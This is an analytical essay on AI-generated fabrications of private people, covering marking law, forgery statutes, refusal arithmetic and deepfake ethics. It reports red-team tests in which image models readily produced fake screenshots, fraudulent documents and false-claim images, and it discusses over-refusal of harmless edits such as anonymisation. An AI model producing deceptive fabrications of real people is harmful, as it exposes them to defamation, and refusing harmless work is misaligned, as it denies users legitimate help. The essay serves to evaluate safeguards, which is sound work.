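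The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, exempt red-eye removal and minor colour adjustments from marking. They require marks for inserted people, replaced faces and "substantial facial modification". The partner-and-baby picture clearly needs a mark. The smiling mourner probably does too, because the Commission's test includes whether an edit affects the picture's meaning. The drunk friend is a closer case, because reddening somebody's cheeks is a small colour change that alters the meaning of the photo.

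The marking duty also covers the confession chat in Daniel's case, which rules about faces and voices leave out. The Commission exempts very short outputs such as single words and icons, but a picture of a whole conversation is more than that.

Article 50 separately requires visible labels on deepfakes. The provider's hidden marks don't satisfy this requirement, because viewers can't see them without a tool. The Commission's definition of a deepfake includes realistic objects and events as well as people, and it doesn't require intent to deceive. But the duty to label falls on people who use AI professionally, so the Act doesn't require someone who posts a deepfake on social media in a purely personal capacity to label it.

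That exemption covers much of what happened in the recorded cases. If Luke's schoolmate had lived in the EU, she could have posted pictures of her invented family without a label, although other laws might have applied. The accounts that edit paparazzi photos may not be exempt. If X pays them regularly, the Commission would probably consider their activity professional, provided they direct their posts at people in the EU or publish them openly online.

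Companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, in which Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) conclude that no single technique is yet good enough for pictures that people share online. Signatories must therefore use both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, the combination OpenAI had already chosen. The code doesn't name C2PA, but IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, considers it the only technology that meets the metadata requirement.

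OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image models, had signed the section for providers by 18 November, according to the European Commission. The Commission's list did not include Midjourney, Alibaba, ByteDance or the maker of Grok. Companies that haven't signed still have to mark their pictures, but they must prove in another way that they comply.

China went further on visible labels. Its *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, in force since 1 September 2025, require them on content that could mislead the public, and also require hidden labels in the file's metadata. A service may omit the visible label if a user asks, but it must first explain the user's responsibilities and then keep a record, for at least six months, of who received the content.

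Such a record would help a court find the person responsible, which the EU's marks are not meant to do. The Commission says the marks concern how a picture was made, not who made it, and that companies should not process information about the creator for marking purposes. This protects a user who makes an unflattering cartoon of a mayor. It also means that a court would learn from a marked picture which service made it, but to identify a forger it would have to ask that company for account records, if the company still had them.

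### What the law offers the person in the picture

No country needs a special deepfake law to punish every deception of this kind. The details vary between countries, but a private person usually has several routes:

| Route | Who brings the case | What they generally have to show | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defamation | The person shown | That somebody told others something false and damaging | Well for the confession chat; less well for the smiling mourner, because a smile makes no clear factual claim |
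| Harassment | A prosecutor, or the person shown if a court can order the behaviour to stop | Often repeated conduct that causes alarm or distress | Well for Luke's case; less well for a single message to a husband |
| Ordinary forgery | A prosecutor | A false document, and an intention to defraud or injure somebody | Possibly for the confession chat, if the court treats a screenshot as a document |
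| Pennsylvania's digital forgery offence | A prosecutor | A forged digital likeness, and an intention to defraud or injure somebody | Well for the drunk friend; doubtful for a chat with no face or voice |

The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Act 35* (2025) created the last of these, and took effect on 5 September 2025. According to Crowell & Moring's *Forged Faces, Real Liability*, the offence covers people who create or spread a deepfake with fraudulent or injurious intent, including those who should have known it was forged. It also covers those who help someone else do this. An image service that fulfils an ordinary-looking request probably lacks the necessary intent.

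*Governor Shapiro Signs New Digital Forgery Law*, from the Pennsylvania Governor's Office, presented the offence as a felony and the law as a protection against scams. According to LegiPlex's summary of the bill, the felony applies only to forgeries that are part of a scheme to defraud or steal. A mundane fabrication, such as the drunk-friend picture sent to an employer out of spite, would therefore more often be a misdemeanour, with a fine of $1,500 to $10,000.

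The law also lets a defendant escape conviction by showing that they took "reasonable action" to warn viewers that the likeness was not genuine, according to InsureReinsure. A caption on the birthday card should be enough, but an invisible watermark probably wouldn't be, because the guests at the party can't see it.

Prosecutors still have to prove that a picture is a forgery, which they failed to do in Bucks County in 2021. Act 35 would not have helped them, because the vaping video was real. Marks could help when a picture is fake, since a valid signature from OpenAI is better evidence than a detector's estimate. But the absence of marks would not have cleared Spone, because a forger could have used a tool that adds none.

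Proof is harder still for the person in the picture. Before Daniel can sue over the confession chat, he has to learn that it exists. He also needs a copy, evidence that he never wrote the messages, and the name of whoever emailed it anonymously. A court may be able to order the email provider to hand over account details, but Daniel would usually have to pay a lawyer to ask for them. If the sender is a former colleague with no savings, Daniel may never recover the cost.

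A criminal case shifts most of the cost to the state, but the police decide whether to pursue it. A picture of two people on a sofa doesn't give them the obvious reason to act that a threat or a large theft does.

Supporters of this view can reply that the law doesn't have to catch every forger to discourage others. Anonymous letters are also hard to trace, and most people don't write them. But discouraging future forgers doesn't do much for someone whose marriage has already ended over a forged picture, which is why supporters of refusals and consent rules want to stop some pictures from being made.

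### Whether refusals only send users elsewhere

People who favor marking images doubt that refusals prevent many fakes. Someone ChatGPT refuses can run an open-weight model at home, alter a screenshot in a photo editor, or fill in a template on a website that produces fake chats. Whoever targeted Cynthia Rehberg only had to attach her work photo to somebody else's post.

A Florida case shows that a deception can require little technology. NBC Miami reports that prosecutors accused a 25-year-old woman of faking threats from a man she had met on a dating app. One message read, "We followed your sister to work." She and a friend reported the messages and obtained a restraining order against the man. When the messages kept coming, the police arrested him for violating it. Investigators later traced the phone numbers and internet addresses to the woman's home and her mother's, and she faced charges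 that included perjury and aggravated stalking.

No refusal by an image service could have prevented this, because the scheme, as prosecutors describe it, used real text messages. The scheme led to charges, as supporters of marking would want, but only after an innocent man's arrest. It also supports the case for refusing, because the messages left phone numbers and internet addresses that police could trace, and a generated screenshot of the same threats would have left no such records with a phone company. If a refusal leads someone to send real messages instead of generating a picture, the messages may be easier to expose.

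People who favour refusals also argue that effort deters casual misuse. An angry former partner may type one request into an app already on their phone, but not bother to install an open-weight model. The case of Luke's schoolmate supports both sides, because she had deceived people for years without AI but might not have been able to make convincing family portraits by hand.

The same alternatives make marking less effective. A forger who wants an unmarked picture can use a photo editor or a fake-chat website, which may add neither Content Credentials nor a watermark. Marking rules are especially hard to apply to open-weight models. The European Commission's guidelines cover a company that builds an image app on a model such as Qwen-Image 2.1, even if the app is open source. The model itself isn't covered, although the Commission encourages developers to build marks into it.

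Marking is also hard to enforce when people run the software on their own computers. A signature is trustworthy only while its key stays secret, and a key that comes with downloadable software is on every user's computer. Bontcheva and colleagues accept that secure keys may be impossible in this case. If a separate program adds a watermark after the picture is finished, the user can skip that program. Developers can instead train the model to produce watermarked pictures, which is harder to undo, but a user can still choose a different model.

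What a refusal achieves depends on how many refused users go elsewhere. Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests for realistic fake chats and 10 of them come from forgers. If 70% of those forgers would find another tool, refusing all the requests prevents three forgeries:

10 × (1 − 0.7) = 3

If the service refuses, 990 honest users are turned away and seven forgeries are still made with tools that may leave no mark. If it makes every chat instead, it produces 10 forgeries, all marked when they leave the service. Seven unmarked forgeries could do more damage than 10 marked ones, but only if the marks reach the people being deceived and those people take notice.

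These numbers are invented, and there don't seem to be any published ones to replace them. Companies such as xAI and Meta have tightened their rules often enough to make a study possible. A useful study would follow the users whose requests failed and count how many gave up, how many rephrased, and how many made the picture with another tool. The companies could roughly count the first two groups from their own records, but they can't see what users do after closing the app.

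## Whether a request reveals a harmful use

Judging an image service's checks requires knowing both the share of harmful requests they stop and the share of harmless requests they stop by mistake. Companies, journalists and academic researchers have run many red-team tests, in which they deliberately try to get an image model to produce what its rules forbid. Most of these tests concern pictures that a grader can recognise as harmful, or false claims about public events. No one seems to have published either figure for mundane fabrications of private people.

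### What OpenAI's figures measure

In its September 2026 test of ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI put "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" in its mixed "other" category. With the main model, 1.64% of the prompts in that category produced an unsafe picture that a user would have seen, compared with 1.53% for the service's second model and 2.08% for the previous version, ChatGPT Images 2.0.

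The drop from 2.08% to 1.64% may be due to chance. OpenAI ran the same prompts through both versions and found no statistically significant difference in how many unsafe pictures got through, in this category or any other. It doesn't publish the number of prompts per category, but the three percentages would fit 15, 14 and 19 unsafe pictures out of about 914, which would mean the main model improved by four pictures.

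Because the category is so mixed, the failure rate for fabricated depictions could be much higher or lower than 1.64%. If 100 of the 914 prompts asked for them, the rate could be anywhere from zero to 15%, depending on how many of the 15 failures were among those 100. The politician's post might not be in this category, since OpenAI counts political content separately. The main model's rate for political content was 0.35%.

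Separate figures still wouldn't measure later harm, because OpenAI's grader checks only whether a picture violates the company's policies. OpenAI says its tests now focus more on the real risk from an output, which should help with pictures that are dangerous no matter who has them. But the tests don't cover what happens when a husband receives the sofa picture.

OpenAI's earlier test better shows how the checks work together. For the *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), OpenAI generated thousands of images from prompts designed to break its rules. An automated grader judged each image, and OpenAI used the consensus of ten judgements.

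| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the rules | 685 | 464 |
| The image check caught | 598 | 357 |
| Only the prompt check caught | 60 | 49 |
| Both checks missed | 27 | 58 |

In standard mode, the prompt check alone would have caught 529 of the 685 images, but the image check caught most of those as well. If the two checks made unrelated mistakes, both would miss about 20 images:

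685 × (87 / 685) × (156 / 685) ≈ 20

They actually missed 27, so a few pictures may have got past both checks for the same reason, perhaps because neither the words nor the picture looked wrong. The evidence for this is weak, because the same calculation for thinking mode gives 56, close to the 58 that both checks missed.

In thinking mode, the prompt check caught only 48% of the violating images, instead of 77%. Thinking mode turns many forbidden requests into safe pictures, and it had probably already done this with the most blatant ones, which would leave requests whose wording revealed less. Requests for mundane fabrications also reveal little in their wording.

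The 27 missed images also include only those the grader recognised as violations. It judged the other 2,427 images in standard mode to be within the rules, and those could easily have included a convincing picture of an acquaintance with a baby.

Both tests used only adversarial prompts that OpenAI had written, so they don't measure how many harmless requests the checks block. Google publishes even less. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* (2026) describes automated tests, human red-teaming and reviews by staff outside the development team, but gives no rates for unsafe pictures or mistaken refusals.

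### What journalists got the services to make

In The Atlantic's *Deepfakes Are Coming for Your Bank Account* (2026), a reporter describes making more than 100 fraudulent images, including prescriptions, bank alerts, social media posts and passports, with little effort about a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0. The model was particularly good at fake screenshots. Some images had mistakes, such as a wrong tax figure on a receipt and a driving route across water where there was no bridge, but a hurried reader could miss them.

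OpenAI's policies forbid fraud. When the reporter asked why the model had made the images anyway, a spokesperson said the company aimed to give users as much creative freedom as possible while enforcing its policies. Google's tools also made fakes, although the reporter found OpenAI's better at faking documents and screenshots.

The reporter didn't count refusals, so the test doesn't give a refusal rate. It also had little to do with private people. The most realistic fakes mostly showed nobody, and a false bank alert harms the person who believes it rather than someone falsely accused. But a model that can make a convincing bank alert can probably also make the confession chat, which is easier to draw.

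For *Google’s New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*, Chomnalez and Rubinson (2025) asked Nano Banana Pro to illustrate 30 false claims that had spread online in October and November 2025. They work for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. The claims were about health, politics, the Middle East, well-known brands and Russian influence operations. The model illustrated all 30 at the first attempt, including the nine that involved public figures.

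One result closely resembles the politician's post. It was a fake screenshot of a political post by the chief executive of Cracker Barrel, an American restaurant chain. The testers had not given her name, but the model added it, along with an account handle that isn't hers. Her company told NewsGuard that she had never said it and had not permitted the use of her name or likeness.

None of the 30 claims concerned a private person. NewsGuard collects false claims that have already circulated, so it would never include one like "Daniel took the petty cash."

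Tests of newer models suggest little has improved. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, reran the Brennan Center for Justice's spring tests on six image generators in October 2026 and found real safety improvements at only one company. The same month, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* reported that OpenAI's new generator illustrated false claims about US midterm candidates in 80% of cases. In early December, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images de ChatGPT produit volontiers de fausses unes* found that the generator also readily produced fake front pages of real newspapers about European leaders.

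OpenAI's models used to be much stricter. In an older NewsGuard test with 20 false narratives, DALL·E illustrated two, Midjourney nine and Grok 16. The prompts were different, so OpenAI's rise from 10% to 80% isn't a precise measurement. Some rise was to be expected because OpenAI chose to stop blocking public figures in March 2025.

All these tests used false claims about public life. In 2025, the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, tested a more ordinary kind of picture by asking six generators to show 15 public figures at a protest. According to Columbia Journalism Review, Grok allowed anything, ChatGPT's generator allowed about half of the figures, and Sora was highly restricted. Being at a protest is neither violent nor shameful, but a picture of it could get some people fired. Sora was strict because it had a likeness restriction, which didn't depend on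 what the picture was for.

The Guardian's October 2026 test was closer to a private person's situation. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini Removed a Hijab in Guardian Tests* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and Grok removed the hijab from a portrait of a woman when asked. Gemini at first declined, citing consent, but later produced a picture of her without it. The chatbots refused some requests to remove a dress, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026). A nudity filter isn't designed to catch uncovered hair, yet such a picture could badly damage a devout woman's standing with her family.

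The woman in the portrait was AI-generated, so nobody's consent was needed. Gemini's first answer was about photos of real people, which suggests that the software either couldn't distinguish a generated face from a real one or didn't check. A service meant to protect private people may have to treat every realistic face as real.

### Requests with a recognisable harmful aim

Academic researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test requests much larger than a journalist's sample. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 669 requests for *FVH-Bench*, all for images that are harmful because of what they enable, including false records, fake conversations and scam screens. Five reviewers read each request, and it stayed in the set only if at least four agreed that it had a clear harmful objective and met some other criteria.

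Eleven image generators refused 2.45% of these requests on average. GPT Image 2 refused the most, at 5.38%, and Grok Imagine Image 2.0 refused 1.05%. The models usually complied even though human reviewers could recognise the purpose from the request. These results don't support the objection that users will hide their purpose, which critics raise against having models judge the likely use.

A model refused 5% of harmful requests in Zhu and colleagues' test, while OpenAI's checks on ChatGPT Images 2.0 caught 96% of the violating pictures in OpenAI's own test. Both results could be correct, because the tests used different kinds of prompts. OpenAI aimed its prompts at its own rules, including those on sex and violence, whereas Zhu and colleagues chose artefacts that can look like ordinary paperwork. They may also have reached the model without all of ChatGPT's checks. The 5% figure is probably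 the better guide to how the model handles requests for fake chats.

Zhu and colleagues then tested software that inspects finished pictures. Existing safety detectors caught between 1.6% and 44% of 500 harmful images. The best version of the researchers' own method caught 90.8% and flagged none of 200 harmless images. For a suspected false record, the method checks whether the picture makes a factual claim, whether there is visible evidence that the claim is fabricated or misleading, and whether the layout makes the picture usable as proof.

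Even that method would probably miss the confession chat. Under its rules, neither an ordinary conversation nor a resemblance to a document is enough to establish abuse. These rules are sensible, because without them the detector would flag every chat and receipt. But a well-made fake confession contains no contradiction for the detector to find. The harmless images were also easy, such as a library search page and the minutes of a meeting. A fairer test for mundane fabrications would include a fake confession that a trainer actually made for a course.

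In *False Claims, Credible Images*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) asked four models to present 1,000 false claims about public matters, each in ten formats. They counted a request as successful only if a grading model gave the picture full marks for conveying the false claim. The table shows the success rates when they simply asked for the picture, for three of the formats and for all ten together.

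| Model | Chat | Social media post | Documentary photo | All ten formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 64.6% | 93.9% | 23.9% | 77.0% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 75.0% | 68.4% | 17.5% | 55.8% |
| Grok Imagine Image 2.0 | 88.3% | 94.7% | 74.6% | 89.4% |
| Seedream 5.0 Flash | 61.6% | 91.9% | 23.0% | 73.2% |

Ye and colleagues attribute the low figures for photos to stronger safeguards. That may be part of the reason, but it is also hard to state in a photo that unemployment has doubled, and an incomplete statement counts as a failure here. The high figures for chats and posts are more relevant to the confession chat and the politician's post.

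GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2 identified all 1,000 claims as false when the researchers asked, but still drew most of them. The researchers therefore had each model check the claim before drawing. This stopped 93.0% of the attempts with Nano Banana 2 and 76.2% with GPT Image 2, but only 35.7% with Grok's model.

A fact check like this could help with the politician's post if the post contradicts the public record. It would also stop the teacher who wants the same post for a lesson on fakes, unless the model made an exception. It can't help Daniel, because no public source shows whether he took the money.

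### Tests that keep the request the same

To test whether a system judges anything besides the words of a request, researchers have to keep the words fixed and change something else. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this with photo editing, applying the same nine instructions to 660 pictures, half harmless and half unsafe, for 5,940 combinations.

When the instruction was openly harmful, Google's model blocked 87.1% of the edits and OpenAI's blocked 81.6%. Whether the picture was harmless or unsafe made almost no difference. Google's model let through 13.1% of the harmful instructions with harmless pictures and 12.7% with unsafe ones. When the instruction was neutral, such as a request to adjust the brightness of an unsafe picture, Google's model blocked only 24.2% and OpenAI's only 22.4%. The researchers' own copy of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen model blocked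 nothing.

OpenAI's model also refused one harmful instruction every time but allowed another a third of the time, although a text filter had given both the same risk score. Yang and colleagues suspect particular words triggered the refusals. If so, a system's refusals may depend partly on vocabulary, even when it seems to recognise harmful intent.

These results are discouraging for the request to make a friend look drunk. That request pairs a harmless party photo with an instruction about somebody's eyes and cheeks, and the systems allowed harmless pictures with neutral instructions most often, about nine times out of ten. However, the researchers used older models, and OpenAI has since added its combined check of the photo and the prompt. Nobody has published the same test of that check.

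Yang and colleagues changed the picture but kept the purpose the same, whereas CASE-Bench, a 2025 set of text requests, varies the purpose. According to *Useless but Safe?* (2026), the set contains 450 requests, each with one context that makes it safe and one that makes it unsafe. Twenty-one people judged the safety of each combination. In three categories, the context barely changed their judgements, and in a fourth, crimes involving children, they considered every request unsafe whatever the context. *Useless but Safe?* leaves out those four categories and uses the other 41 to study conversations in which a user clarifies what they want.

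People accept a request in one setting and reject the same words in another, which supports judging a request by its likely use. But the context in CASE-Bench is true because the researchers wrote it, whereas users of an image service supply their own context, and a forger would supply a safe one.

The nearest equivalent for pictures is *MPCI-Bench* (2026), which tests how well an AI agent judges whether to send an existing image, given who is sending it, whom it shows, who will receive it and on what terms. An agent that handles somebody's email may have all of this information. An image service usually has information only about the sender, and often just an account name. No benchmark for image generators seems to test the same request about a real person with both an honest and a dishonest purpose.

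Benchmark designers lack the same information when they write their rules. The policy in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) forbids deceiving people about identity or authenticity "for malicious purposes, such as theft or defamation". To apply it, a grader has to know the purpose. The purpose is clear in one of the policy's examples of harassment, a public post that combines doctored pictures of somebody with calls for others to harass them, but a mundane fabrication comes with no such text to show its purpose.

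Researchers also have good reasons not to run these tests on real people, since a defamation test would need defamatory pictures of them. *VETO* (2026), a benchmark of harmful edits that includes defamation, uses AI-generated people instead. This may not distort the results much for private people, because the software recognises an invented face no better than it recognises Daniel's. However, such a test can't include anyone who might have agreed to the edit.

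### Harmless requests that services refuse

*OVERT* (2025) is a benchmark for over-refusal, with 4,600 harmless prompts that look risky and 1,785 unsafe ones, across nine categories. Because the harmless prompts differ from the unsafe ones, a better filter could in principle learn to tell them apart. But the trainer and the forger may ask for a fake confession in the same words, in which case the prompt alone would not show a filter which request is harmful.

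Yang and colleagues found that Google's model blocked 14.0% of benign edit requests and OpenAI's blocked 11.5%. Both had their highest block rate, about a fifth, on requests to hide or anonymise something in an unsafe picture, even though such edits make the picture less harmful. On a separate set of everyday photos, the rate for Google's model fell to 3.6%, which is probably closer to what ordinary users experience.

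*VisualErase* (2026) reports a similar problem. In September 2026, the researchers gave a GPT-based image service a photo of the singer Taylor Swift and asked it to make her unidentifiable. The service rejected the result at its final check. A single rejection doesn't show how often this happens, and there may have been a reason for it that the researchers couldn't see. But if the service was applying a rule about real people's likenesses, it blocked an edit that would have removed a likeness.

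### Why most refusals could be mistakes

When harmful requests are rare, most of the requests that even a good filter refuses are harmless. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 0.5% are harmful. Its filter refuses 90% of the harmful requests and 2% of the harmless ones.

| | Requests | Stopped | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 5,000 | 4,500 | 500 |
| Harmless | 995,000 | 19,900 | 975,100 |

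Only about 18% of the refusals are right:

4,500 / (4,500 + 19,900) ≈ 0.18

The result depends heavily on how rare malicious requests are. Nobody outside the companies knows this, and the companies may not either. If 0.05% of requests were malicious instead of 0.5%, about 2% of the refused requests would be malicious.

The result is no better with measured rates. Yang and colleagues found that Google's model refused 87.1% of malicious requests and 3.6% of harmless ones. At those rates, the filter would stop 4,355 malicious requests and 35,820 harmless ones out of the original million, so about 11% of its refusals would be right. That estimate is generous, because the harmful purpose was explicit in the test's malicious instructions.

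In the original example, the filter could wrongly stop no more than about 0.45% of harmless requests if half its refusals were to be right. Zhu and colleagues' detector made no mistakes on its 200 harmless pictures, but 200 is too few to show an error rate that low. A detector that wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless pictures would have about a one-in-twenty chance of making no mistakes on 200 of them.

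A filter can be worth having even if a low share of its refusals are correct. In the first example, it turns away between four and five honest users for every malicious one. If the honest users lose a birthday card and the malicious one would have gotten somebody fired, many people would accept that tradeoff. They would be less willing to accept it if most of the malicious users went to another tool, or if the honest users included a mourner who wanted her own face changed.

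### When honest and dishonest users send the same words

The filter in the example can catch 90% of malicious requests only if they differ detectably from harmless ones. But 1,000 people might send exactly the same request for a chat in which Daniel from accounts admits taking the petty cash. Ten are forgers and 990 want it for something harmless. A filter that uses only the words of the request can't distinguish the two groups, because its input is identical every time.

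If the filter refuses the request, it stops all 10 forgers and all 990 honest users. If it allows the request, it stops nobody. It could also refuse at random, with some probability r, and it would then stop on average 10r forgers and 990r honest users. The share of refusals that are right is

10r / (10r + 990r) = 1%

The r cancels out, so only 1% of the filter's refusals are correct, which is the share of forgers among the people asking. A stricter setting stops more forgers, but it also stops more honest users in the same proportion. A more capable language model wouldn't help, because the filter already interprets the request correctly. The message Melissa Sims was jailed over is an extreme case, since its wording mattered only because of a court order.

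In most real traffic, some malicious users reveal themselves and others don't. Suppose 3,000 of the 5,000 malicious users in the earlier example learn to write exactly as honest users do. The filter still catches 90% of the other 2,000, or 1,800 people, but only 2% of the 3,000, or 60. Its overall catch rate falls from 90% to about 37%. It still refuses 19,900 honest users, so fewer than 9% of its refusals are now correct.

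Besides the words of a request, a service can look at the uploaded photo, the earlier conversation or the account's history. This evidence, like the answer to a follow-up question, helps only to the extent that it differs between honest and dishonest users. If the trainer and the forger both say the fabricated chat is for a course, their answers don't help the service tell them apart.

The service therefore has to choose one response for all 1,000 people who send identical requests. It can still choose one that is more useful to the 990 honest users than to the 10 forgers, such as a chat with an invented name.

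## Whether the wrong lies in making the picture or in deceiving with it

A confession chat with an invented name wrongs nobody, because no real person appears in it. If the trainer insists on the real Daniel, the service has to decide what it owes him. If making the picture wrongs Daniel, neither a label across the top nor her promise to keep it on her laptop excuses it. If the wrong begins only when the picture deceives somebody, requiring Daniel's consent is too strict, because it rules out many pictures that would never fool anyone.

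Much of the philosophical work on this question concerns sexual videos. Benn's *Deepfakes, Pornography, and Consent*, for example, tries to explain why people object when others use images of them to make deepfake pornography. Most readers will agree that somebody who makes a fake sexual video of a colleague has wronged her even if he never shares it. It is much less obvious that he would wrong her by making a fake picture of her holding a baby and never sharing it.

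### Whether the person would object

De Ruiter (2021), in *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*, proposes three tests: whether the person shown would object to how they are represented, whether the picture deceives viewers, and what its maker intended. The paper defends the first test partly by ruling out other explanations of what makes deepfakes wrong. Deepfakes don't always deceive, since a man who edits his wife into a late-night show hasn't fooled her. The potential to do harm isn't enough to make a technology wrong, since chainsaws have that potential too. Realistic falsehood can't be the problem, because films are full of it. The remaining explanation is that a deepfake uses the face or voice of a real person, who may not want to appear that way.

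De Ruiter draws on Kant to explain why this matters. People have wills of their own, so others shouldn't use them merely as a means. But that applies to any disregard of someone's wishes, so de Ruiter turns to the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty to explain what is special about a face. Merleau-Ponty held that people are their bodies, rather than having them. Other people know us by our faces and voices, and our social identity depends partly on what we show them. Someone who makes a realistic fake of us interferes with how that identity forms.

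De Ruiter concludes that people have a right to digital self-representation, which means others may not put them into hyper-realistic footage in ways they would object to. The right doesn't give people control over every representation of themselves, so it doesn't cover a rude cartoon.

This right is weaker than a consent requirement. De Ruiter accepts a deepfake made without the person's "known, foreseeable, or probable disapproval", so the surprise birthday card is acceptable if the friend is likely to laugh. A likeness restriction would forbid the card because nobody asked her. Defending such a restriction with de Ruiter's argument requires a further premise, perhaps that an image service predicts objections too poorly to act without explicit consent.

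In the case of the smiling mourner, much depends on who wants the edit. A widow who asks for the smile is choosing how to present herself, but she may well object if a cousin adds it because the album looks gloomy, even if everyone who opens the album knows about the edit. De Ruiter cites a similar worry about software that could make a politician's audience seem to leer or look bored. Whoever does this uses the listeners to convey a message about somebody else.

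The invented family fails the objection test more clearly. Luke didn't want to be shown as his schoolmate's fiancé, and her affection for him doesn't change that. Consent doesn't settle every case either, because the two friends who fake a holiday photo for an immigration officer would still fail the tests of deception and intent.

### Harm when nobody believes the picture

Rini and Cohen (2022) argue in *Deepfakes, Deep Harms* that a fake can hurt the person it shows even if it deceives nobody. They retell a legend about the American politician Lyndon Johnson, which they consider almost certainly untrue. Johnson tells an aide to spread a rumour that his opponent has sex with pigs. The aide protests that no one will believe it, and Johnson replies that he just wants to make the man deny it.

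Rini and Cohen say the opponent suffers "illocutionary harm" because somebody has illegitimately forced him to say something he didn't want to say. They compare it to the self-criticism that the Chinese Communist Party extracted from its members under Mao. They think this harm is more than distress or a damaged reputation, because it abuses people specifically as speakers.

A fake can do this even when what it conveys is true. In the short story "Cat Person", a student's friend takes her phone and sends a man a blunt rejection. The student does want to be rid of him, so she can't honestly disown the message, but she would never have put it that way. A fabricated picture of two people together on a sofa could put them in the same position if they were secretly seeing each other, because they would have to either lie or confirm the relationship.

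Luke's friend knew at once that the family was invented, but his sister still ended up explaining it in public. In the mourner's case, strangers might ask the widow how she really felt about her husband's death. Even if they believe her answer, she has had to discuss something that was none of their business.

Rini and Cohen concede that rumours, forged letters and text messages sent from someone else's phone can do the same harm. They think deepfakes matter because bored teenagers and rival colleagues can now do that harm without any skill. But people face unwelcome questions all the time, and a sceptical look at dinner doesn't force anyone to confess. The harm is more serious when it would be harder to stay silent, which depends on who has seen the picture.

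Rini and Cohen also consider fakes that mislead the person shown. In one experiment they cite, people who saw doctored photos of themselves with broken pencils or unsealed envelopes were more likely to remember breaking the pencils or leaving the envelopes unsealed. In another, people who saw a doctored video of themselves cheating at a gambling game were willing to sign false confessions. Rini and Cohen imagine somebody slightly altering a victim's recordings again and again until the victim no longer trusts their own memory. Adding one smile to an album is far less extreme. Still, the widow might come to remember smiling, and it should be up to her whether to take that risk.

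Illocutionary harm and false memories both require someone to see the picture. On this account, the wrong can begin after the picture is made but before it deceives anyone.

### Authority over one's own image

Kirkpatrick offers the consent view more support in *Deepfakes at face value* (2026). Other philosophers had explained the wrong by the harm deepfakes do to victims, to trust in recordings or to society. Kirkpatrick objects that a deepfake can be wrong even if it harms nobody, because people have a legitimate interest in deciding how others may use their image, and the maker of a deepfake can usurp that authority. The argument resembles a common view of trespass, on which someone who picnics in an absent neighbour's garden and leaves no trace does no damage but makes a decision that belonged to the neighbour.

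It is hard to say how far this authority extends, because people sketch, describe and daydream about each other without asking. *“Hollow Pursuits” and the Right Not to Be Simulated* (Young, 2026) discusses an episode of *Star Trek* in which an engineer privately builds simulations of his colleagues. It argues that imagining a colleague is different from having a computer produce a version of her that responds. But the right Young proposes concerns interactive stand-ins, and a picture of an acquaintance with a baby isn't interactive. A still picture falls somewhere between a daydream and a simulation, and it isn't clear that making one is enough like trespassing to require permission.

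In *Deepfakes and Dishonesty*, Flattery and Miller (2024) instead analyse typical deepfakes as failures of honesty and ask which of the people involved are dishonest, and in what way. This question is useful for mundane fabrications because the maker and the deceiver may be different people. If two comedians make the sofa picture for a sketch and somebody in the audience sends it to one comedian's husband, only the sender has been dishonest. But dishonesty can't explain the widow's complaint against her cousin if the cousin captions the photo "smile added".

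### The norms of the setting

As Young summarises it, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity treats privacy as a matter of whether information flows appropriately for its social context, rather than as secrecy or individual control. The theory doesn't locate the wrong in either making the picture or deceiving with it. Nissenbaum describes a flow by its sender, its recipient, the person it concerns, the kind of information and the terms on which it passes. For example, a doctor may properly send a patient's diagnosis to a specialist but not to the patient's employer.

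A mundane fabrication involves at least two flows of information. A real photo goes into the image service, and a picture that implies something about a person comes out and goes to other people. At the funeral, the widow probably expected relatives to share photos among themselves. Adding the smile at her request fits that expectation. Posting the edited photo as proof that she was glad violates it, because it gives a false account of her grief to people who were never meant to hear about it. The cousin's edit is harder to judge, because families have long chosen flattering photos for albums, but there is no settled custom about inventing a mood.

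The invented family breaks the norms both for using someone else's pictures and for presenting them to an audience. Luke's sister shared pictures of her children with people she knew, and the schoolmate used them to tell strangers that the children were her own. The comedy sketch breaks neither norm, because both performers supply their photos for it and the audience expects fiction.

This approach requires facts about the recipient and the terms, which an image service rarely has, and judging the likely use presents the same difficulty. The norms themselves may also be unjust. *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026) examines how gender norms, family dynamics and taboos shape the harm from deepfakes. In a family that punishes a daughter for being seen with a man, a fake picture of the two at a café could be dangerous, but the norm would be partly to blame. Nissenbaum's theory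 lets people criticise a setting's norms by asking whether they serve the setting's purposes and values, although software would struggle to do that for every family.

### What people say in surveys

Kugler and Pace (2021), in *Deepfake Privacy*, ran three studies of public attitudes. The main one used a representative sample of American adults and compared reactions to different kinds of deepfake video. Labelling a pornographic deepfake as fictional did not make people think it less wrongful. People judged non-pornographic videos substantially less harshly if the videos were labelled as fictional or did not show inherently defamatory conduct, such as illegal drug use.

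The respondents therefore seem to have treated sexual fakes as wrong in themselves and other fakes as wrong largely because of what viewers might believe. Kugler and Pace make a similar distinction in American law. They argue that bans on deepfake pornography should be treated like bans on sharing real intimate images without consent, but that defamation law is probably the only way to deal with other deepfakes.

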